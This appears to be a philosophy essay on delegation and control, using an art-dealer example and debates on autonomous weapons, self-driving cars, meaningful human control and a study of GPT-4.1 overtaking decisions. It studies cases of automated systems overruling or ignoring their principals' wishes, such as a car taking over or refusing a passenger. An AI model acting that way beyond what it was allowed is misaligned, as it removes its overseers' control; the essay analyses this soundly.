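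But a subordinate can have more control than his superior in another sense. A mafia captain tells her associates to "get rid of Collin". They could have ordered him to leave Chicago for good, but they torture him to death. The captain could have prevented his death by saying nothing, while the associates could fine-tune what happened to him. Himmelreich thinks the associates are more responsible than she is, given the options they had.

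He also describes armies in which commanders have most of the control but soldiers have most of the information, because soldiers can't report everything they see during a battle. In such a group, it may be hard to find anyone with enough control and information to be fully responsible.

Ines has more power to prevent the purchase, but Tom has more power over how it goes, so asking which of them has more control can be misleading. If Ines becomes vaguer about what she wants, she can still prevent the purchase, but she leaves more of the details to Tom. That matters if she cares which drawing she gets, but not if any good one will do.

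### Commanders and autonomous weapons

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, had already used a version of the two conditionals to answer an argument about autonomous weapons. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. On this argument, the drone can't be responsible because it isn't a moral agent, and the commander isn't responsible because she didn't decide to bomb these soldiers. A human who made the same decision probably would have been responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for what they do, and Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007.

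Himmelreich replies that the commander did have control, though not over the bombing of these soldiers. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if she gives the order and doesn't occur otherwise. If she tells a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, she controls the bombing of the compound. If she only tells it to patrol, it might attack different targets or none, so she doesn't control the bombing of any particular target. But she still controls whether the drone is out there, bombing some target or none. He calls this a probabilistic outcome, and by controlling it she controls the risk of harm.

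He supports this with two comparisons:

- A killer has two victims and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. He doesn't control which of them dies, but that would hardly excuse him.
- A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. She meant well and may not deserve blame, but she can still be asked to explain why she took the risk.

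In 2016, Roff and Moyes demanded much more control over autonomous weapons, writing that a weapon should not move from one attack to the next without a human order. Himmelreich accepts that, without such an order, the commander doesn't control the particular attack, but he denies that this leaves nobody responsible.

Many people will feel that the commander is responsible for this bombing, and not merely for having taken a risk. Himmelreich shows that three claims can't all be true: that she does not control this particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for that bombing. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a weaker notion of control, on which the first claim seems false. People who believe in moral luck reject the second, because they think we can be responsible for outcomes we don't control. Himmelreich rejects the third. He thinks the intuition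 is right that she has to answer for something, but is not a reliable guide to what.

The philosophers Oimann and Tollon think researchers in this debate often talk past each other because they do not fully state their metaphysical assumptions. The three claims support this view, because two people could agree on everything the drone and the commander did and still disagree about whether there is a gap.

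One can also concede the point about control and argue instead that the commander couldn't have foreseen what the drone would do, as Roff and Danaher have suggested. Himmelreich replies that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes, that armies test weapons before using them, and that we expect more foresight from people when the stakes are high. He doesn't claim that his reply is conclusive.

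Himmelreich's argument seems strong enough to show that the commander must answer for sending the drone, but it shows very little about whether she controls what the drone decides. The outcome she controls includes every attack it might make and the possibility that it makes none. If Ines sends Tom to the sale with a free hand, the outcome she controls in the same sense is that he goes there and buys either something or nothing. She could have this control whether Tom acted on her known preferences or ignored them completely. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a particular result can be and still belong to the outcome that the commander controls.

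A better question here is how narrow an outcome can be while both conditionals remain true. For a drone on patrol, the narrowest such outcome may be little more than that the drone flies. In the table, it was that the gallery gets this drawing, which is narrow enough to matter to Ines. For a delegate, it will usually lie somewhere in between, and a principal who wants more control has to narrow it.

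### Can a preference take the place of an order?

Ines gives an order in the table, whereas she says nothing in the known-preference case. To cover that case, we can change the first column's heading from "Ines orders the drawing" to "Ines wants the drawing" and assume that Tom and Rosa both know what she wants and act on it. The rest of the table can stay the same. The gallery still gets the drawing in the first four situations and in none of the others, so both conditionals are true if $i$ can be her preference.

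Himmelreich's definition requires an intention or a similar state of mind, but his footnotes suggest that he would interpret this requirement broadly. He counts any mental state that plays a certain role as an intention, and says it can be a belief together with a desire. He also counts plans and policies as directives, and notes that subordinates may understand their superiors' intentions without being told.

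The 2019 definition, which mentions orders, gives a different result. An order to buy the drawing would make no difference, since Tom would buy it anyway, but an order not to buy it would. If only orders counted, her control over the purchase would be her ability to forbid it. Himmelreich says that the definition mentions orders for convenience and gives only a sufficient condition for control, so he doesn't rule out other kinds of control.

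There are better reasons to doubt that a preference is enough. Unlike an intention, a preference often doesn't settle what to do. Ines may want the drawing and also want to save the money for a new roof, without having decided between them. If Tom buys the drawing, Tom has settled the matter, not Ines. A belief and a desire play the role of an intention when they move someone to act, and here Ines's desire moves Tom.

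Now suppose Anne never ordered anything. Bert notices that she hates Collin and shoots him to please her. He would not have done it if she hadn't hated Collin, and he would have done it in all the nearby situations in which she did. If her hatred counts as $i$, she made a difference to the killing just as she did when she ordered it. But it seems strange to say that she controlled the killing when she didn't know anyone was paying attention to her feelings. One could reply that control is only one condition of responsibility, and that Anne isn't responsible because she had no idea what Bert would do. That may be right about blame, but it doesn't make it less strange to say that she controlled the killing.

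Writing about groups in *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, Szigeti argues that control that isn't causal can't be a basis for holding anyone responsible. This doesn't count against the known-preference case, because Ines's preference affects the purchase causally, through Tom's knowledge of that preference.

In the second story, Anne has no plan to get things done through Bert's attention to her wishes. Ines presumably has such a plan. She employs Tom to buy for her and expects him to use what he knows about her taste. This is a policy, so it counts as a directive in Himmelreich's wide sense. By itself, the policy gives her control only over whether the gallery gets something she wants. Her preference for this drawing then determines which lot that is. Together, the policy and the preference make both conditionals true for the drawing, and they seem close enough to an order. Without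 the policy, her preference is only a fact about her that other people can act on if they like.

This goes a little further than Himmelreich, who takes the structure of an organisation as given and leaves aside the power to set it up. Ines exercised that power when she hired Tom and left the buying to him.

Even with the policy, a preference is not always as good as an order. Rosa can carry out an order on her first day, but she can't act on a preference she has never heard of. If only Tom knows that Ines wants the drawing, the gallery will get it in the first two situations and miss it in the third and fourth. The positive conditional is then false, and Ines controls whether the gallery gets the drawing only if Tom's absence is too unlikely to count as a nearby possibility. Backups therefore protect a principal who relies on known preferences, rather than orders, only if they know her preferences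 as well as Tom does.

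## Do a principal and a delegate act together as one agent?

On the difference-making account, Ines and Tom are two separate parties, one of whom affects what the other does. Perhaps they are better understood as a joint agent, whose members' contributions together make up one action. Tom's bid in the saleroom would then be part of something Ines is also doing, even though she decided none of the details. Wiland points out in *Moral advice and joint agency* that a conductor makes no sound and a basketball coach doesn't play, yet both belong to the group that performs.

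Philosophers disagree about what turns two people's actions into a single action. Their usual example compares two friends going for a walk together with two strangers walking side by side down a street. A passer-by might not be able to tell which pair is which.

### What acting together requires

Michael Bratman explains the difference by what the people intend. Suppose the activity is building up the gallery's collection. On his account, Ines and Tom share an intention to do this if three conditions hold:

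- Each of them intends that they build up the collection.
- Each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and by way of more detailed plans that mesh.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Two plans mesh if it's possible to carry out both. If the gallery has $10,000, Tom's plan to spend $5,000 on Thursday meshes with Ines's plan to keep $3,000 for the roof. If she plans to keep $6,000, their plans don't mesh, and Tom or Ines has to adjust.

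Ines and Tom can share an intention to build up the collection even if she never mentions the drawing, and his purchase can be one step in carrying out that intention. But they don't share an intention to buy this drawing. She may not even know it is for sale, and she can hardly intend that they buy something she has never thought about. So on Bratman's account, the known-preference case involves a joint action, but only when the action is described broadly, as building up the collection.

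Margaret Gilbert holds that people act together only if they have also made commitments that oblige each of them to do certain things and entitle the others to expect those things. If Tom left the sale early to go to the cinema, Ines would be entitled to complain, even if the sale turned out to have nothing she wanted.

Bratman's account fits equals best, because each party adjusts to the other. It also requires both to care about the shared activity, and many subordinates don't. *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro 2011) opens with a passage from Marx in which wage labourers experience the connection between their tasks as the capitalist's plan and authority. On Shapiro's view, such people can still act together if they accept their parts in a plan that somebody has designed for the group. Tom could be indifferent to the collection and work only for his salary. But he would have to accept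 the plan that he buys what Ines wants, so somebody would have to tell him about the plan, though not about the drawing.

Shapiro also says that authority adds an intention on each side. The superior intends the subordinate to adopt her orders as parts of his own plans and revise the rest to fit. The subordinate intends to do so, and they both know this. In the known-preference case, Ines gives no order about the drawing, so Tom has nothing to adopt. He is only ready to drop the drawing if she rings to forbid it. If he intended to obey her and then ignored the call, he would be irrational. But *Authority, Delegation, and Plans* (Adamo 2023) points out that it doesn't follow that people in Tom's position ought to obey, since the superior's plan may be misguided or immoral.

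Christopher Kutz requires less of the participants than Bratman does. He distinguishes executive intentions from subsidiary ones. An executive intention concerns the whole activity and gives rise to more specific intentions, while a subsidiary intention concerns a task within the activity. Ines has the executive intention that the gallery build a collection. Tom's intention to buy the drawing is subsidiary to hers if he sees the purchase as his part in her project. If he bought the drawing for his own flat and later gave it to her, he would not have been taking part in her project.

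Kirk Ludwig's account of proxy agency depends mainly on roles. When a company's spokesperson announces a merger, the company has announced it, because the people concerned accept that her statement counts as the company's. If everyone accepts Tom as the gallery's buyer, the gallery buys whatever he buys in that role. (Himmelreich's "proxy action" differs in requiring the superior to control which subordinate acts.) Ines has to accept Tom in the role, but she doesn't have to communicate anything about the drawing. Tom's reason for raising his hand doesn't matter either. The purchase would also be the gallery's in the same-taste case, and a bronze that Ines hated would be hers as much as a drawing she had wanted for years.

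### Orders, advice and remarks over lunch

Wiland holds that two people act together when one obeys the other's order. If Homer orders Barney to rob Moe's bar and Barney obeys, they rob it together, and so each of them robs it. Most systems of criminal law would also treat Homer as a robber. Giving the order can't be enough to make him one, because he isn't guilty of robbery if Barney ignores it. Wiland concludes that only the fact that they robbed the bar together can explain Homer's guilt.

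That last step seems insufficiently supported. If Barney ignores the order, Homer hasn't caused a robbery either. So when Barney obeys, the law may be punishing Homer for intentionally causing a robbery through him, which doesn't require a joint agent.

Wiland extends the account to advice, provided that the adviser means to direct the other person and invites him to rely on her. American federal law punishes someone who "counsels" a crime the same way as someone who commands it. But a person who only reports what she thinks, or what she would do in the other's place, isn't giving advice in this sense. If Ines remarks over lunch that the drawing is lovely and doesn't mean to suggest anything, she hasn't directed Tom, so if he buys it because of her remark, they haven't bought it together on this account. Likewise, Anne didn't shoot Collin together with Bert when Bert had merely noticed that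 she hated Collin. The known-preference case counts as joint only if Ines's original instruction to buy what she wants was a direction.

Even when one person successfully directs another, not everything the second person then does is a joint action. Wiland imagines a man on a runaway trolley who could turn it, killing one person and saving five. He can't decide until Sophie, sitting next to him with injured arms, firmly advises him to turn it, and he does. Wiland thinks they save five lives together, but that it would be a little odd to say they turn the trolley together and very odd to say they move his arm together. Similarly, Ines and Tom may build the collection together, while only Tom chooses when to raise his bid.

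Wiland also mentions a case in which one person has a great deal of control over another, but the two may not be acting together. A man steals a candy bar because someone will kill his family if he refuses. He hardly seems to be exercising his own agency, so perhaps only the person threatening him is acting.

### One person deliberates and another acts

Saba Bazargan-Forward thinks that two people can divide the work that one agent normally does alone. One deliberates about what to do, and the other carries out the decision. In *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor*, Bazargan-Forward (2022) argues that promises, agreements, commitments in shared action and even requests, which aren't binding, can set up such a division. They do this by giving the executor a "protected reason", which is both a reason to do something and a reason to disregard most considerations against it.

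Blomberg's *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (2024) discusses Bazargan-Forward's main example, in which an Olympic athlete hires a thug to maim her rival. The thug promises to do it and does. The purpose of the maiming is to help the athlete win, even if the thug has no idea why she wants it done. To find out why she was attacked, the victim has to look beyond the thug to the athlete.

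According to Bazargan-Forward, the athlete has "constitutive control" over the purpose of the thug's act, meaning that her reasons determine its purpose without having to cause anything. Suppose that after hiring him, she learns that somebody may kill her rival if the rival competes, and she now wants the rival out of the competition to save the rival's life. The purpose of the maiming changes immediately, even if she can no longer contact the thug. The act would still have her purpose if he had forgotten his promise and attacked the rival for his own reasons, as long as the promise was still in force and he did what he had promised.

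If this is right, Ines could give Tom's purchase its purpose without sending him any message about the drawing. Suppose she wants the drawing because it completes a set of studies, and Tom doesn't know this. If he has agreed to buy what she wants, his purchase has the purpose of completing the set. But this is also true in the same-taste case, because the agreement is in force there and Tom does what it requires. It is also unclear whether Ines is the one who deliberates. An executor carries out a conclusion, and Ines may not have reached one if she wants both the drawing and the new roof.

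Communication is more central in the theory of vicarious action, because on that theory an act takes its purpose from the person who demanded it. If nobody demanded the drawing itself, the purchase can take its purpose from Ines only if her standing arrangement with Tom counts as a demand.

Blomberg doubts that anyone can change the purpose of an act from a distance. He imagines throwing a stone at a neighbour's kitchen window out of spite and noticing, with the stone in mid-air, that the kitchen is on fire. The crash may warn the neighbour, but the thrower can't turn the throw into a warning by changing his mind. In another example, someone decides to go to the gym because exercise helps him sleep, and then forgets about it. A week later, he goes because a poster has made him want a six-pack. He does what he decided to do, but not in order to sleep better.

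Blomberg concludes that the deliberator's reasons can give the executor's act a purpose only if they cause the act in the right way. If the thug maims the rival only because she insulted him in the street, the athlete's reasons don't explain why he did it.

The gallery case supports Blomberg. Suppose that on Thursday afternoon, after Tom has switched off his phone, Ines decides that the drawing would make a good present for her sister. Perhaps Tom is now buying a present. But if she decides that she doesn't want the drawing at all, he will still buy it. So control over the purpose alone would let her change what the purchase is for, but not whether it happens. Bazargan-Forward doesn't claim otherwise. As Blomberg explains, Bazargan-Forward holds the athlete accountable for the fact that the maiming took place on the basis of her ordinary causal influence on the thug.

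Abraham Roth makes the bolder claim that people can act on reasons that only somebody else knows. Suppose two colleagues are driving to a conference, and the one with the directions says "turn left". On Roth's view, the driver turns left because that is the way to the conference, although only the navigator knows that it is. Adamo develops this idea, arguing that a plan stores the reasons for which somebody made it, and that whoever follows the plan acts on those reasons. *Divided agency, manipulation, and regret*, however, argues that it is problematic to say that the executor literally acts on the deliberator's reasons.

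The known-preference case doesn't depend on who is right about this. Tom knows that Ines wants the drawing, and that is his own reason for buying it. But he may not know why she wants it, and this will matter if something unexpected happens. For example, if the drawing turns out to be a good copy, he has to know whether she wanted the image or the artist's own work.

Adamo also says that a plan stops passing on its reasons if the person following it reconsiders what to do and chooses the same action for a new reason. Tom would do this if he set out to buy the drawing for Ines, began to wonder whether it was worth having, and then bought it because he thought it was the best lot. Nobody watching would notice that he had moved from the known-preference case to the better-judgement case.

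### Is a supervised machine a partner or a tool?

In 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. After a fatal crash that year, Tesla said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that we should see the car in such cases as a junior partner in a collaboration with people, rather than as acting independently, because it pursues a goal within certain rules and under the supervision of someone who can stop it or take over.

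Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her father watches is acting on her own. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it his way, she is collaborating with him, even if she does most of the work. The car resembles the child raking leaves, because somebody else chooses where it goes. It may have several partners, since the passenger sets the destination while the manufacturer decides how the car drives and updates its software. Nyholm therefore thinks we should determine who is responsible by asking whose preferences about driving style the car conforms to and who can stop it.

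This comparison combines the questions of who starts the activity and whose goal it serves. The answers can differ when someone acts on a known preference. If the child knows that her father wants the leaves gone and starts raking before he says anything, she starts the activity but it serves his goal. The same is true of the research group head's email program if it declines an invitation without consulting her because it has learned that she doesn't want to attend such events. Nyholm's discussion of cars suggests that the goal matters more to him, so he would probably call the email case collaboration as long as she was supervising the program.

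The main objection to Nyholm is that supervision doesn't make two parties collaborators. A passenger can intend to use the car to get home, while the car's aim is only to reach a certain address. Neither has to intend that they drive home together, so Bratman's first condition can fail even when the car does its job well. Gilbert's account rules the car out because only a being that can have obligations can make the commitments she requires. John Searle thinks the intentions involved in acting together are a basic biological phenomenon, which would exclude all machines. Shapiro's conditions on authority don't help Nyholm, since they apply only to parties who already share an activity.

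If the car is not a partner, we can treat it as an instrument that is also an agent. People have used animals in this way for thousands of years. A dog that guards a warehouse pursues goals under supervision, but we don't need a theory of collaboration to decide who is responsible if it bites a visitor. Its trainer has to prepare it properly and warn buyers about the risks, and its handler has to protect bystanders. If a dog and a machine with a random component each have a 5% chance of injuring someone, it seems to make no moral difference which one a person uses. Designers have more control over software than trainers have over dogs, so the standards for software should be stricter.

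Nyholm could reply that the child with the rake need not intend that she and her father do the gardening together either. He seems to use "collaboration" for any work that one party does toward another's goal and under the other's supervision, a weaker notion than Bratman's. If so, much of the disagreement is about what the word means. Both sides hold people responsible for these machines, and for similar reasons. Those people chose to use the machine for a purpose, could supervise it, and could find out about the risks.

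The examples in this dispute were mostly cars and military robots, but a language-model assistant can also state its plan, ask about its user's plans and revise its own to fit. Both sides are functionalists, who define mental states by the role those states play, so they would find it harder to deny that such a system could satisfy Bratman's conditions. But the assistant can be useful without satisfying them. If the email program declines the right invitations, the head of the research group gets what she needs, whether or not the program intends for the two of them to answer her mail together.

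Even if a delegate is called an instrument, considerable control is a more sensible standard than the complete control one has over a hammer. Control is considerable when it is extensive and robust enough for the situation. Complete control over what another agent does, when, how and with what exact result is practically impossible. Even a jealous husband who wants to decide whom his wife meets doesn't want to decide how often she blinks. Complete control would also make delegation pointless.

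Employers and the heads of research projects have considerable control over other people, and usually nobody objects. The law often makes employers pay for harm their employees cause, which is called vicarious responsibility. In vicarious agency, what one person does at another's command counts as the commander's own act. The control in these relationships extends only to the person's role. Ines may check what Tom buys for the gallery, for example, but not what he does in his free time.

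This standard fits delegation well, but it concerns how much control a principal should have without specifying what that control consists of. Ines might have considerable control because Tom follows her preferences, because she can forbid a purchase, or both. The analogy with vicarious agency is also less helpful when a delegate acts on a known preference, because vicarious agency begins with a command.

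### Sharing a project without controlling the purchase

In the better-judgement case, Ines and Tom may well satisfy Bratman's conditions for building up the collection together. They both intend to do it, and his plan to buy the best lot meshes with her plans. But he would have bought the same lot whatever she thought of it, so sharing the project gives her no control over which lot he buys.

Accounts of joint agency presuppose some control when they require one party's plans to respond to the other's. If Tom stopped adjusting his plans to Ines's altogether, they would no longer be acting together in Bratman's or Shapiro's sense. He might still be her proxy in Ludwig's sense, but that would not give her control over him.

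Joint agency can make control more dependable. If Tom has committed to buying for Ines, he has a reason to follow her preferences even when he isn't feeling fond of her, and she is entitled to complain if he doesn't. This partly answers Pettit's worry about service that depends on goodwill, although the reliability of a commitment still depends on the person who makes it.

It also helps to explain why Ines doesn't control the rival dealer who buys the drawing to keep it from her. He responds to what she wants as precisely as Tom does, but he has no part in her project. Tom does, so if he buys the drawing because she wants it, she buys it through him, even though she never mentioned it.

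## Whose reasons must the delegate respond to?

If Ines counts as buying the drawing through Tom only when he buys it because she wants it, then whether she buys it depends on his reasons. In a 1998 book on moral responsibility, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of how control depends on reasons. They were writing about one person acting alone, and they called the control such a person needs to be responsible "guidance control".

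Fischer and Ravizza look at the mechanism that leads to an action, such as deliberation, habit or an irresistible craving. A person has guidance control over the action if the mechanism responds to reasons and is the person's own.

Responsiveness combines receptivity, which is recognising reasons, with reactivity, which is acting on them. A drug addict may have excellent reasons to stop, such as keeping her job and her friends. If she can't see them when the craving comes, the mechanism behind her action isn't receptive. If she sees them but would take the drug however strong they were, it isn't reactive. Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be receptive to the relevant reasons in many circumstances but reactive to them in only some. Someone who knows she should see a dentist but rarely goes can therefore still be responsible for staying at home.

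The requirement that the mechanism be the person's own excludes decisions that come from brainwashing, manipulation or drugs. If a hypnotist makes Tom bid, the bid isn't under Tom's guidance control, even if he stops when the price gets too high.

Guidance control depends only on the mechanism that actually produces the action, not on any backups. Bert shot Collin, but Ben or Bob would have shot him if Bert hadn't, so Bert made no difference to whether Collin died. Bert still had guidance control over the shooting, because his own deliberation led to it and could have responded to the reasons against it.

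### When the mechanism is another person

When Ines delegates, Tom's judgement is the mechanism that picks the lot, and it can respond to reasons without responding to hers. In the same-taste case, Tom would not have bought the drawing if he had found it dull. He has guidance control over the purchase, which helps to make him responsible for it but doesn't give Ines control.

Tom's judgement also isn't Ines's own in the way her deliberation is. Wood (2026) suggests how a mechanism outside a person might still belong to that person. If someone sets an office thermostat to 72°F, the adjustments it makes to the heating and air conditioning are his in a sense, because he wanted the room at that temperature. Tom's purchases might be Ines's in the same sense, because she appointed him to buy what she wants.

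Delegation also requires more reactivity than responsibility does. A person who only occasionally acts on her reasons is still responsible when she fails to, because she could have acted on them. But if Tom recognised Ines's wishes every week and acted on them only twice a year, she could blame him but would have little control over him.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted guidance control to machines in their theory of meaningful human control. A tracking condition replaces reason-responsiveness. A tracing condition, which requires someone who understands the system and can answer for it, replaces ownership. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes tracking as a requirement that a system respond to whichever human moral reasons bear on the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with conditionals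 in the style of the philosopher Robert Nozick. For a reason $r$ and an action $b$, they can take this form:

$$\text{if } r \text{ held, the delegate would do } b$$

$$\text{if } r \text{ did not hold, the delegate would not do } b$$

These conditionals resemble Pettit's and Himmelreich's, but here a reason varies rather than a preference or an intention. Reasons can depend on facts about the world, such as the fact that the drawing has a repaired tear, which Ines would dislike. Tom tracks this reason if he turns down the drawing because of the tear and would have bought it undamaged.

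The relevant reasons may also include some that aren't the principal's. Kozlovski imagines a passenger who wants to get home for a football match and doesn't mind a little speeding, but the car should still obey the traffic laws. Similarly, Tom may not steal the drawing, however much Ines wants it. A delegate has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, but the condition doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant.

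Wood objects that people control many things that don't respond to moral reasons. Suppose a colleague who could fall ill in a cold room is coming to a meeting. The office's owner has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat can't detect that reason. A smarter thermostat that kept him comfortable might even cool the room because he was wearing a thick sweater. Wood argues that he would still control it and that the failure would be his.

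This seems right, and it shows that control doesn't require a delegate to respond to every reason the principal has. But the thermostat does respond to the temperature its owner wants. If he had set it to 68°F, the room would be cooler. It can't respond to his reasons for wanting that temperature, so when those reasons change, he has to change the setting himself. Ines employs Tom partly so that she doesn't have to give new instructions whenever her reasons change.

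Wood also describes how people can make every final decision and still not be in control. Some armies use software that recommends targets. If officers trust it more than themselves and simply accept its recommendations, they have "offloaded" their will onto it. Ines would do something similar if she signed whatever Tom put in front of her. Only Tom's reasons would explain the purchases, even though she had approved each one.

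### The car that brakes well but ignores the trip

In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged a person's reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. If a car steers right, the driver's reasons may include all of these, starting with the most proximal:

- She intends to steer right.
- She intends to leave the motorway.
- She plans to go home.
- She plans to go to bed early.
- She wants to do well in her profession.

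Veluwenkamp (2022) notes that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't define the scale exactly, but that proximal reasons are often simpler and closer in time to the action.

A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way perfectly and still ignore the driver's plan for the trip, such as getting home safely rather than quickly. Someone who checked each manoeuvre separately might find nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues describe the same problem with the email program. Over a week, it declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so they receive a disproportionate number of the refusals. The head of the research group is strongly committed to supervising her students, but she would not have noticed this pattern from any single refusal.

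Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that when reasons conflict, the car should act on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over, because her wish to drive has come into conflict with a more distal reason, her safety.

Under this rule, Tom would stop bidding for a drawing that Ines badly wants if the price threatened her plan to mend the roof. She might be grateful, but people also depart from their plans knowingly, and a delegate who always put her plans first would never let her do so. The rule works well for Lucy because she has presumably not noticed the obstruction. If Ines has thought about the roof and still wants the drawing, Tom has much less reason to stop.

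### Do driving models respond to stated reasons?

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons people give an AI model affect its driving decisions. They gave vision-language models a picture and a text description of a car that had followed a cyclist for 24 seconds. The opposite lane was empty, but a double solid line made overtaking illegal. In an earlier study, a clear majority of experts on automated vehicles had recommended overtaking anyway.

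The researchers asked three OpenAI models what the car should do. In some versions they added 13 kinds of reasons taken from interviews with experts, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The models received these as a general policy that put avoiding physical harm first and did not mention the cyclist. Each version ran 30 times. Without the stated reasons, no model ever chose to overtake. With them, the models chose to overtake this many times out of 30:

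| Instruction about how to reason | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reason step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Explore each option as a separate branch | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The researchers then added an oncoming car and tested GPT-4.1, with the branching instruction and the 13 reasons, in 120 combinations of circumstances. They fitted a statistical model to the results. It put the chance of overtaking at 12.4% when the oncoming car was 1.7 seconds from a collision, nobody was behind, the passenger was in no hurry, the car had followed the cyclist for 12 seconds, and GPT-4.1 could explain itself at any length. Changing one of these at a time gave:

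- 74.3% if the oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away
- 34.9% if there was a vehicle behind
- 11.9% if the car had followed the cyclist for 24 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant
- 5.6% if the passenger was in a hurry
- 0.2% if GPT-4.1 had to explain itself in a few sentences

It makes sense to overtake more often when the oncoming car is further away. The passenger's hurry is harder to interpret, because it is the only circumstance on the list that directly concerns what the passenger wants, and it made overtaking less likely. One could defend this as the caution of a good driver who won't be rushed. But if the hurry was a reason to overtake, GPT-4.1 responded to it in the wrong direction. Tracking a reason must therefore mean more than behaving differently when the reason is different, since GPT-4.1 did that here.

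A delegate that responds to reasons should also be unaffected by things that aren't reasons. The length of an explanation is not a reason to overtake or to stay behind, yet it affected the odds of overtaking more than anything on the road did. In an earlier set of runs with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 chose to overtake 28 times out of 30 when its explanation could be any length, and never when it had to be short.

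Suryana and colleagues' experiment can't show which of the 13 reasons mattered, because the models always received all of them together. They also chose the setup for the second part partly because it agreed with the experts. They claim only that stated reasons are associated with decisions, not that the models use the reasons internally. They left out newer models because of cost and limited access, so the numbers may not apply to current models.

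GPT-4.1 followed the experts' stated reasons more readily than the passenger's wish to hurry. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the car should respond to what the passenger wants or to what there is good reason to do.

### Her reasons or good reasons?

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act. On Donald Davidson's influential account, it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but not a normative one. Both proximal and distal reasons can be motivating or normative.

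If Tom tracks the reasons that actually move Ines, he may track bad ones. She might want the drawing because she thinks it is an original, although Tom can see that it is a copy. Or she might want to burn it in front of the artist's widow. Veluwenkamp concludes that systems should track normative reasons, and supports this with the theory of guidance control. An addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will produce it, but she lacks control because she doesn't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

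But if Tom tracks only good reasons, the better-judgement case becomes a problem. He buys the lot he thinks is best for Ines's collection. If he is right, there is a good reason for her to have it, and he would have bought the bronze if the bronze had been better. He seems to meet the tracking condition, perhaps more fully than in the known-preference case, where he might buy a mediocre drawing because she wanted it. Yet he would have bought the same lot whatever she wanted. If a delegate can meet the condition while ignoring the principal's wishes, meeting it doesn't put her in control.

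Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it doesn't. A man who visits a woman because she is his mother has an agent-relative reason. If he visits her because it will make someone happy, his reason is agent-neutral, and he would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. For a classical utilitarian, all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Any moral reason a car's passenger has is then also a reason for its designer, so a car that tracks these reasons isn't tracking the passenger's reasons in particular.

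Suppose the best lot is worth buying because it is beautiful and many people will enjoy seeing it. That is as much a reason for the city museum to have it as for Ines. So Tom's response to that reason doesn't connect his purchase with Ines rather than with the museum.

Veluwenkamp sees three ways for defenders of the theory to respond. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which many consequentialists would reject. They could require systems to track motivating reasons, but they would then need a new justification, because the theory of guidance control wouldn't support that requirement. Or they could use the tracing condition, instead of tracking, to decide who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, which is reasonable if the aim is to find someone who can answer for a harm. But tracking then requires only that Tom respond to good reasons, whoever has them, which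 doesn't help determine whether Ines controls him.

Two examples from Kozlovski suggest that neither kind of reason is enough alone. A passenger wants his self-driving car to drive over his neighbour's flower bed in revenge, and it seems sensible for the car to refuse. A gambling addict wants to go to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it is much less clear that a car should overrule it. One proposal is to specify in advance which reasons the system may assess. The car could then refuse to leave the road but could not refuse a destination.

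The delegate could also respond to a corrected version of the principal's own reasons. Some philosophers think that what a person has reason to do depends on what would motivate her under ideal conditions. Veluwenkamp points out that, on this view, a system should track these ideal motivations rather than her actual ones. Some of these philosophers also believe that everyone would have the same motivations under ideal conditions. If so, the delegate would again be responding to nothing specific to Ines.

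But Tom can idealise much less than that. He can correct her factual mistakes, such as whether the drawing is an original, and leave her desires alone. This wouldn't justify giving her the better lot when she knows about both and prefers the other, or refusing to drive the gambler if he understands what he is about to do.

### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues agree that systems should track normative reasons, but they argue that the reasons relevant to an AI program's work belong to particular people because they come with roles. The head of the research group has a reason to make time for certain students because she is their supervisor, and a reason to keep unpublished work confidential because she is a member of her institution. Perhaps everyone has some reason to respect confidentiality, but that reason applies to her correspondence because of her position, so a program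 that acts on it is tracking her reasons and not just reasons in general.

This answers the question of who is responsible fairly well, but the question of control less well. Any owner of the gallery would have a reason to buy the best lot it could afford, so if Ines sold the gallery, its new owner would have the same reason. Tom responds to this reason in the better-judgement case, so he can respond to the owner's reasons while ignoring what Ines wants.

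Baum and colleagues can avoid this result because, in their account, the role doesn't fully determine the program's purposes and limits. The principal states these herself, and two reasonable people in the same role may state them differently. Her statement makes the program respond to her in particular, not to just anyone who might hold the position.

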